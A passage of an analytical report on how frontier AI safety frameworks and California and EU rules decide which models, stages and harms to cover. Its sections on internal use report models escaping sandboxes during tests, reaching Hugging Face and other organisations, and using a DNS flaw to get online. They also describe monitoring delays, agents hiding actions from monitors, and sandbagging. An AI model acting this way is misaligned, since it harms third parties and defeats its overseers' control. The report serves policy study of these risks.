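Smaller versions get the most lenient treatment. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Quantizing a model means storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The leniency makes sense for a quantized copy, which can rarely do anything the original couldn't, but less so for a fine-tuned one, because training on a specialised subject can improve exactly the skill that the model lacked in earlier tests.

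The exception also applies only if the parent model was below High, so fewer of OpenAI's new small models will qualify as more of its strongest models cross that threshold. This is a good restriction, because a distilled model can gain much of its parent's ability without its safeguards. A smaller model trained mostly to reproduce useful answers may refuse dangerous requests less reliably than its parent, so its residual risk could be greater even if it is no more capable.

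New tools can change what a system can do without changing the model's weights. A model that can explain how to attack a network becomes more dangerous if it can also run programs, read the results and try again. Meta lists several such additions, including code execution, tools for biological analysis, agent software and new kinds of input such as images or speech, and covers them if they materially increase capabilities in a tracked domain. Meta tests a model with the tools available in its planned deployment, so the result may no longer hold if a product team later adds another tool.

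OpenAI's framework covers tools in two ways. It applies to an agentic system that substantially extends the frontier, and it applies again to an old model if "significant new features" make the existing reports inapplicable. The same clause covers letting customers fine-tune a model and releasing its weights.

Releasing the weights is the clearest case of a model that stays the same while its risk changes. The developer can no longer watch how people use the model, suspend accounts or withdraw it, and users can train away its refusals. Meta must update a preparedness report promptly when a move from closed to open release materially alters its earlier assessment. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model if its weights will be public. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded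 that even that version fell short of the High threshold.

Only a rise in capability triggers Anthropic's separate analysis. If the company offered an already analysed model with a powerful new tool, it would need to do the analysis only if it regarded the result as a significantly more capable model. Analysis of other changes can wait. Anthropic describes its current protections in each Risk Report and promises either to keep to that description or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report.

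### The older triggers and what replaced them

The early frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to run new evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for them whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy required them after every fourfold increase and every three months, and Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 to run them for every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute accounts for both the number of training operations and the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both is a fourfold increase.

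How often these triggers would require testing depends on the speed of progress. In an example in its current policy, Anthropic imagines that compute and training efficiency each triple in a year, which makes effective compute grow ninefold. At that steady rate, the time in months until effective compute has grown by a factor m is:

t = 12 × ln(m) / ln(9)

A doubling takes 3.8 months, a fourfold increase 7.6 months and a sixfold increase 9.8 months. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three-month clock would therefore have required tests well before the compute trigger would have. That trigger would have mattered mainly when a single large training run produced a sudden jump.

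Anthropic paired its fourfold interval with a sixfold "buffer". If tests showed that a model was at least a factor of six in effective compute short of a dangerous ability, Anthropic could scale up by a factor of four and test again with a factor of 1.5 left. Together, the two numbers supported an argument that the schedule was safe, but that argument only works if testers can tell how far a model is from a threshold.

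In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't give confident predictions. It had also finished its latest round of evaluations three days late. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and that the three-month cycle had pushed its teams to evaluate often rather than thoroughly. It lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with informal estimates.

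Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic used the fourfold trigger to define a model as "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. The trigger last appeared in version 2.2. The current phrase, "significantly more capable", has no numerical threshold. The policy still includes a schedule, but it now sets the dates of the company's reports.

OpenAI's second version contains no compute multiple either. OpenAI says in it that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it now releases models more often. A trigger based on the amount of training would miss some of those gains. The plausible-chance test that replaced it tracks capability more directly but is harder to check.

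Anthropic's tests were three days late, which probably made no difference to anyone's safety. But because the rule set a numerical limit, the company could recognise the lapse, publish it and change the rule. If it judged a model "not significantly more capable" when others inside the company disagreed, there would be no comparable moment when it had plainly broken its policy. Only employees could enforce the old rule, because outsiders couldn't measure effective compute.

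### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice handles the same problem with written conditions. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company judges this separately for each systemic risk, so a new model might qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks.

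The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

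The company then compares the new model with it:

1. It must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are quick to run. The company may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. There must be no known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable ground to believe that the risk has grown.

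The company must also leave a margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. This matters because scores on short benchmarks are noisy. Suppose the reference model answers 40% of 200 questions correctly. If the two models' results are statistically independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, so a new model that scored 49% would still be within the usual 95% range of chance. With 2,000 questions, that range shrinks to about 3 points. A company that treated every statistically insignificant increase as "equal" would have a reason to use small benchmarks. The required margin should discourage this.

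The company must still assess the risks of a model that qualifies. The exemption mainly reduces outside scrutiny, since the company doesn't have to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk or give them free access to it after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified, the company can also omit the updates it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

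Compared with the companies' own rules, the Code requires the developer to run at least some tests before claiming the exemption, and to consider tendencies and safeguards as well as capability. Its weakest part is the first condition for a reference model, which lets a model from early 2025 serve as the standard merely because it was already on sale, even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. Companies therefore don't have to review old products, but this relies on the assumption that those products were safe enough.

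### Why companies keep a separate document for the law

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that Californian and EU law cover. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework OpenAI supplies under the EU's Code. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold, and OpenAI wants to be free to use its own definitions in it and to go beyond what the law requires.

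The two documents can therefore cover different models. If a general-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be mediocre, OpenAI could reasonably leave it out of the Preparedness Framework. But if OpenAI offered it in the EU, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk, so the legal document would apply, at least until the Commission accepted that the model was less capable than the best. Conversely, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could be unexpectedly good at finding software flaws. It would be below both legal thresholds, so only the Preparedness Framework would cover it unless the Commission designated it.

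The legal document applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might evade the company's oversight. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track, and much smaller disasters than that framework does.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance frameworks. It wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand to meet every obligation. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, and Anthropic deals with statutory definitions in the compliance frameworks.

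There are good reasons for this separation. Legal definitions differ between jurisdictions and change at different times, so a voluntary policy that had to follow all of them would be long and hard to use. A company is also more likely to set an ambitious goal if missing it isn't an offence. But the separation probably reduces what a regulator can enforce. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and OpenAI has identified the governance document as that framework. If OpenAI broke a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework, it isn't clear that it would have broken this part of the law.

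*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin calls Anthropic the first company to supplement its policy with a weaker compliance framework, and objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does cover some internal models, so on Calvin's account the voluntary document has the stricter rule.

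### Disputed releases

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get a separate system card. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing safety tests to the public, though companies publish them voluntarily. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that the model's better performance made a safety report more important.

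OpenAI gave a fuller reply in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote that the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. He said the safety considerations, while substantial, were therefore different from those for a frontier model.

The reply fits the plausible-chance test well. If OpenAI had found o3 to be below the High threshold, a weaker model with no new features was unlikely to reach it. But when GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April, the public could not yet read the test or compare the model with o3. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April and released o3 on 16 April. GPT-4.1 was much better than GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. By OpenAI's figures, it solved about 55% of the problems in a widely used set of software repairs, against 33% for GPT-4o.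 Whether it was a significant advance depended on whether it was compared with GPT-4o or with o3.

Companies' current frameworks and the EU's Code would treat such a model differently. Under Anthropic's framework, it would need no separate analysis if a stronger model already had one, but it would appear in the next Risk Report. Meta would have to produce a report if it had trained the model from scratch, even if a stronger model was already on sale. If the model was an update, its improvement in coding might count as a material increase in a capability relevant to cyberattacks. Under the EU's Code, the developer would struggle to show that the model was similarly safe to GPT-4o, because its coding scores were higher, but might succeed by comparing it with o3. OpenAI's argument is therefore defensible under several of these systems, but only Anthropic's and Meta's would probably have led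 to a public assessment.

Comparing models' capabilities can also miss changes in behaviour. Soon after GPT-4.1 was released, Owain Evans, an AI researcher in Oxford, reported that it gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o did when both had been fine-tuned on insecure code. This shows that a model weaker than o3 can still behave in ways that tests of o3 wouldn't reveal, although it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 posed a catastrophic risk.

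Google's dispute was about whether an experimental release needed published documentation. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It also said it had tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul summit commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them.

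The experimental label on Gemini 2.5 Pro should matter little, because Google had opened the model to paying subscribers, and a malicious subscriber could use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. A trial with a few chosen users, by contrast, limits how much harm a model can do and gives the developer time to learn. Meta's rule for controlled deployments is better designed, because it depends on the share of users who receive the model and still requires a preliminary assessment before deployment.

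xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report, though nobody seriously argued that the model fell short of the frontier. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI released no results at first. The only framework it had published by then was a draft from February, which applied to unspecified future models not yet in development, so it was doubtful whether the draft covered Grok 4. xAI published a final framework and a Grok 4 model card in August, about six weeks after the launch.

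## Internal use, training runs and tests

Before releasing a model, a developer has usually trained it for months, tested it with tools and let its own staff work with it. A framework can start to apply at any of these stages. METR gives three examples of when developers schedule evaluations: during training, before deployment and after deployment. But a developer may measure a partly trained model's capabilities to prepare for release, without assessing whether the training run itself is dangerous.

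### Why the starting point depends on the harm

Suppose an unreleased model could help a novice produce a pathogen. Before its release, an attacker could use it only by stealing the weights or finding an accomplice on the staff. The developer can therefore leave much of its work against misuse, such as training the model to refuse, until shortly before release. It has to secure the weights earlier, because they are worth stealing as soon as the model has this ability, which may be well before training ends.

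A model that acts against its instructions can do harm without any outsider using it. It only needs a way to act, and developers routinely provide one. In reinforcement learning, the model often runs programs, sees the results and tries again. Evaluators testing its hacking ability ask it to break into a computer system. Employees who use it for their work may give it access to the company's code and internal messages.

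Meta makes the same distinction in its framework. It expects catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical or biological weapons to come mostly from people who misuse a released model, but it considers loss of control about equally likely with any type of deployment, including internal.

Cyberattacks can be a risk both before and after release, however. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a criminal after release, but it can also use that skill during training to escape the environment meant to contain it, so a developer that thinks of cyberattacks only as misuse will start its precautions too late.

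Internal use may be the main source of danger from models that can automate AI research. A company could gain more by using such a model to build the next one than by selling it. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because those systems could influence both the training of later models and the evidence companies use to judge them. A misaligned model could therefore affect later models that the public uses, even if nobody outside the company ever used the misaligned model itself.

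### Where the companies' rules begin

Anthropic's policy covers internal models for two kinds of risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. If Anthropic determines that an internally deployed model could pose such risks, and that they significantly exceed those of every model it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Each Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally since the previous report still seem reasonable.

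Biological weapons risks don't trigger this rule, which makes sense as long as outsiders can't reach the model. The deadline is weaker, because it runs from when Anthropic determines that a model's risks are significantly greater, not from the model's first use. If employees start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 15 April, the analysis is due on 15 May, 75 days after the first use. The policy doesn't limit how long Anthropic can take to decide. It also refers to models that Anthropic deploys internally, so it probably doesn't cover a model that is still in training or that only evaluators use.

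Meta's Critical level applies to development directly. A model reaches it if continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example during training or while engineers build software around the model. A model also reaches it if its deployment would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk in the planned setting. In either case, Meta promises to continue development only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A summary table in the same framework sets a looser condition, allowing development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta also limits its protection of a Critical model's weights to what is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

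Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and to give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate", in what it calls an internal-use risk report. If Meta later releases the model, its public preparedness report will include evidence of risks observed during internal deployment, but the public may learn nothing about a model that Meta never releases.

OpenAI requires safeguards only before deployment for models at the High capability level, but also during development for models at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But it objected that the framework has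 little detail on how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so isn't much of a commitment.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at the time, so requirements that start at that level did not yet apply.

### What California and the EU require

California's Senate Bill 53 deals with internal use mainly through the framework it requires of large developers. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of any internal-use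 assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The law is less helpful on testing. A developer that gives a model to another company mainly for development or evaluation hasn't "deployed" it. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it under either provision.

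The EU's rules apply earlier in development to a model that the developer intends to sell. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins when its large pre-training run starts, and the Code of Practice requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout that life. Companies choose "trigger points" in advance, such as an amount of training compute or a widening of access, and run lighter evaluations when a model reaches them. They must complete a full assessment before they put the model on the market.

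Coverage is less clear for a model that stays inside the company. The AI Act exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could keep its strongest model for research and argue that it is exempt, but the argument would be weaker if the model wrote code for the company's products.

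OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only for the risk that they evade oversight. This seems narrower than the Californian statute, where that risk is one example of what internal use could lead to. OpenAI's reading of the statute leaves out, for instance, an employee who uses an unrestricted internal model to plan an attack.

### Incidents during tests and training

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several incidents. By August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Meta disclosed that an independent testing company had misconfigured a test, and that a model still in development got onto the internet and hacked a third party's system, according to a news article that appears as Office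 of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). This suggests that a framework should cover outside testers too, because a developer's own precautions are of little use if a contractor connects the model to the internet by mistake.

*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September an OpenAI research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get past network restrictions and gain limited internet access. By then, OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its research environments.

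Greater persistence probably makes such incidents more likely. OpenAI wrote that during internal evaluation, another model often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. The new model sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Persistence also makes a model useful for long tasks, so developers are unlikely to train it away.

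OpenAI has since reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). With so many organisations involved, it is hard to treat the Hugging Face break-in as an isolated accident, though many of the incidents may have been trivial.

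### What the companies changed

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload separately to decide whether it could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes this and the stricter rules that followed. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. It also separates risky workloads from the internet so that compromising a single service shouldn't be enough to reach it.

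OpenAI also began monitoring more of its training runs and tests. It previously concentrated on internal deployments and large reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and didn't monitor every test or training run that used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, including some models it hasn't rated Critical. For Astra, which OpenAI suspected of having reached the Critical level, it monitors all use with tools.

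Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the case looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A model could therefore keep working for up to an hour after the system first flags a problem.

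By November, OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. If the August schedule still applies, nearly all the delay comes from deciding whether to stop the model. A model that works faster than its supervisors can do a lot in an hour, so OpenAI could probably gain more by letting the system pause suspicious runs automatically and having staff restart the harmless ones.

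OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Fortune interprets the Preparedness Framework as having committed OpenAI to a pause at the Critical level while it worked out further safeguards.

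Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its own policy doesn't seem to have required either step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February. In its current policy, Anthropic makes some commitments that depend on what its competitors do, and says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

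### Training resumes, and the framework stays as it was

OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on 28 August. After the September incident, it stopped training again and also paused internal use of its frontier models, both for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, and used them to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

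That last finding is only partly reassuring, because it comes from OpenAI's own exercise and rules out only trivial routes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had meanwhile done a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the patches.

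OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised Preparedness Framework that it promised in August. It was still using the existing framework's ratings on 5 November, when, according to CNA, it classed GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes protections from training to release but doesn't replace the framework. OpenAI's strictest rules on training and testing are therefore in blog posts, which it can change more easily than a framework. It is also doubtful whether California could enforce them.

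According to IT之家, the November post says frontier training environments no longer have a live internet connection. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, staff may let it use the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. Moving a model from training to internal use therefore removes one of the strongest protections, which is a good reason to require a decision at that point, whatever the framework requires at release.

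### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make one before continuing a training run. In its November post, OpenAI describes safety cases as part of its own process and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, IT之家 reports. OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, proposes shared standards under which developers would demonstrate their safeguards before their models pass capability thresholds.

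For a training run, such a case could rest on several arguments:

- The model isn't able to escape or do serious damage.
- The environment would contain it if it tried.
- Monitoring would catch it in time.
- The model has no tendency to try.

Anthropic recommends a similar mixture for the whole industry. It expects developers to rely mostly on the first argument while models are weak, and more on the others as it becomes harder to rule out that a model could cause a disaster.

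Each argument must still hold for the model at the next review. If developers review a training run every two weeks, a case based on the model's lack of ability must allow for two more weeks of training. This requires a safety margin, which developers have found hard to measure.

Combining containment with monitoring can help a great deal if the two fail independently. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one run out of 10,000, and the monitors miss 5% of escapes. In a million runs, the model would escape about 100 times, and the monitors would miss about five of those escapes. But the weakness that METR and Redwood found would have let agents hide their actions. If a model capable of escaping is also more capable of evading the monitors, the number of unnoticed escapes could be much closer to 100.

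Evidence about a model's tendencies is the hardest to trust, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Meta lists this among its loss-of-control scenarios. Anthropic adds that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a safety assessment, and a misaligned system could then manipulate the evidence. The value of a safety case therefore depends on whether reviewers are willing to reject it, and for now most reviewers work for the company that wants to continue training.

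### The costs of starting earlier

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. eWeek overstates this by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If a company uses 40% of its compute for monitored inference, monitoring adds 8% to its total. Even if the company monitored everything it ran, monitoring would take up a sixth of the enlarged total. This is expensive at the scale of a frontier developer, but it isn't prohibitive.

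Delay may be a greater burden. In the roughly eleven weeks between the July incident and 1 October, OpenAI held up some of its most advanced training for at least 25 days (two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September). It also kept many smaller workloads on hold until it could move them to secure environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it acknowledged that the September pause had hurt it competitively.

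Those drawbacks support Anthropic's argument for not promising to pause alone, since a developer that falls behind may also lose some of its ability to do safety research. The argument is a stronger objection to long pauses than to having a framework cover training at all, because most work can continue under isolation and monitoring. It is also weaker for a model that might attack outside systems during training, because a competitor's recklessness doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI to run such a model without adequate containment.

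Some of the restricted research is safety research. Evaluators learn whether a model can attack a well-defended network by letting it try, and a model without tools or a realistic target may seem less dangerous than it is. When Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations, it reduced the chance of another break-in, but for several weeks outsiders had less evidence about what its models could do. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Simulated networks can replace some live targets, but convincing ones take time to build.

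The case for covering training and testing is still strong when a model is capable and has tools. The 2026 incidents happened at stages that rules based on release leave out, and the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test. The case is much weaker for small models and for the initial phase of training, when a model only predicts text and cannot act on anything. OpenAI's monitoring rule separates these situations reasonably well because it requires both a minimum level of capability and the use of tools. Its main weakness is that a model can pass the minimum partway through a training run, so OpenAI must either keep measuring the model during training or apply the rule from the start to any run that might reach the minimum.

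## Which harms count

When a developer decides which harms to assess, it first excludes those below a minimum severity. It then applies inclusion criteria that exclude some very large harms, for example because they develop slowly or because nobody knows how to test for them.

### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles smaller harms through its other safety work. Senate Bill 53 (California Legislature, 2025) sets a much lower threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in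 property damage or loss.

Anthropic gives no figure. Its examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds is more specific and covers novel chemical or biological weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a large payments company. Nobody is hurt, but the company and its customers lose $5 billion.

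| Document | Severity floor | Is the risk of this attack in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not on its own |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident | Yes |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | Only if the model also did something on the law's list |
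| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | No figure | Almost certainly not |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | No figure; "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects | Unclear |

An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that SB 53 requires both a large harm and a certain kind of conduct by the model. The conduct can be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of the developer or user. Cyberattacks also count, but only if the model carries them out itself. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls these attacks "autonomous". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes them as attacks "without meaningful human intervention", though it wrongly presents the harm and the conduct as alternatives.

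The risk is in scope if the model planned and ran the attack by itself, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model at every step, even though the loss is the same. A court might also have to decide how much of the $5 billion is a loss of "property", since much of it would be lost business.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework more clearly includes this attack, because it covers large cyberattacks whether the model acts alone or helps a criminal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a damage floor at least 40 times the attack's cost, but it doesn't require the damage to come from a single incident. A model that made one such attack easy would probably make many of them easy, and 40 of them would cost $200 billion. OpenAI could therefore have good reason to restrict the model even though no single attack reaches the floor.

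Meta's answer is unclear because its cyber scenarios refer to "significant financial loss" without giving an amount. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) suggests that frameworks are meant for economic damage on the scale of tens of billions of dollars, which would exclude the attack. For comparison, the paper cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

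The floors also differ in their ratio of financial damage to casualties. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats $100 million of damage as equivalent to one death or grave injury, while California's figures imply $20 million. OpenAI's floor is therefore relatively hard to reach through financial loss alone. This matters most for cyberattacks, which usually cause financial losses rather than deaths.

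### The criteria for including a harm

Meta looks for risks that meet four criteria, and OpenAI, which acknowledges Meta's influence, uses nearly the same four and adds a fifth:

- **Plausible:** the company can identify a causal path from the model to the harm. Meta must also be able to describe at least one scenario along that path that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic**, or in OpenAI's version **severe:** the harm is large enough.
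- **Net new:** nobody could currently cause the harm at that scale, with those skills or at that cost without general-purpose AI (in OpenAI's version, without frontier AI).
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent or repair it once it has begun.
- **Measurable** (OpenAI only): the company can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm.

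Slow harms are hard to judge under these criteria because a developer has to decide in advance whether people could reverse them. If companies and governments gradually handed important decisions to AI systems until people could no longer take them back, the harm would develop over years but might still qualify as irremediable. A developer that wrongly assumed people could reverse the process would leave this harm out of its framework.

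Meta doesn't seem to apply this criterion strictly. One of its cyber scenarios is fraud on a huge scale, including scams in which a criminal spends a long time winning a victim's trust before taking the money. The authorities can sometimes recover part of the loss. An epidemic also takes months to spread, and vaccines can limit it. Meta is right to include both, but it could have used the same reasoning to include other slow harms. SB 53 is stricter about fraud because it requires a single incident. Ten thousand separate scams that each took $200,000 would cost victims $2 billion in total but probably wouldn't count.

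Whether a harm counts as "net new" depends in practice on how narrowly the developer describes it. The criterion seems to exclude anything criminals can already do. Criminals already shut down hospitals with ransomware, so "a ransomware attack on a hospital" isn't net new, but "simultaneous attacks on 200 hospitals by two people with no training" probably is. A developer can make almost any harm qualify by specifying a cheaper attack or a less skilled attacker, or exclude it by describing it in general terms.

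Which harms count also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares against what was available without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Meta compares against existing tools other than general-purpose AI, and those tools keep improving. If specialised biology software made a certain weapon easy to design, the weapon might no longer count as net new under Meta's criterion, even though a chatbot that taught novices to use the software could still make an attack more likely.

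Measurability is the most questionable criterion, because it depends on the state of testing rather than on how dangerous the harm is. It has a practical basis, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But a developer that tracks only what it can measure may neglect the risks it understands least. Meta has no separate measurability criterion, but its requirement for a scenario that it can simulate has much the same effect.

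Anthropic worries about AI that could automate research in energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now it evaluates only the automation of AI research, again partly because this is easier to assess. It also expects AI systems to be especially good at AI research, and automating that field could speed up all the other threats, so its choice is easier to defend than one based on ease of assessment alone.

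### What happens to a harm that fails

Meta's framework excludes catastrophic harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy. Meta regards these harms as serious but handles them through other safety and integrity processes. The framework's requirement that Meta reduce a risk before deployment doesn't apply to them, and neither does its promise to publish a report on the results.

Meta keeps some other outcomes under investigation until it has threat models good enough to measure them. A model can also reach Meta's Critical level by introducing a new catastrophic risk whose likelihood or severity the company can't adequately characterise or limit with current methods. Meta can therefore apply its strictest rules to a risk it can't measure, but only if it notices the risk.

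OpenAI puts severe risks that don't yet meet its criteria into "Research Categories", where it develops threat models and tests and, where feasible, publishes summaries of its findings. The five categories are:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in a test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, or surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources
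- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Some of these categories already affect OpenAI's decisions. For instance, if a model sandbags, OpenAI should find a test that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. If a model can undermine safeguards and has reached High or Critical in a tracked area, OpenAI must account for that when it argues that its safeguards are adequate. The weaker treatment matters more for autonomous replication, because the only listed response is to make it a tracked category.

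### The EU's four risks

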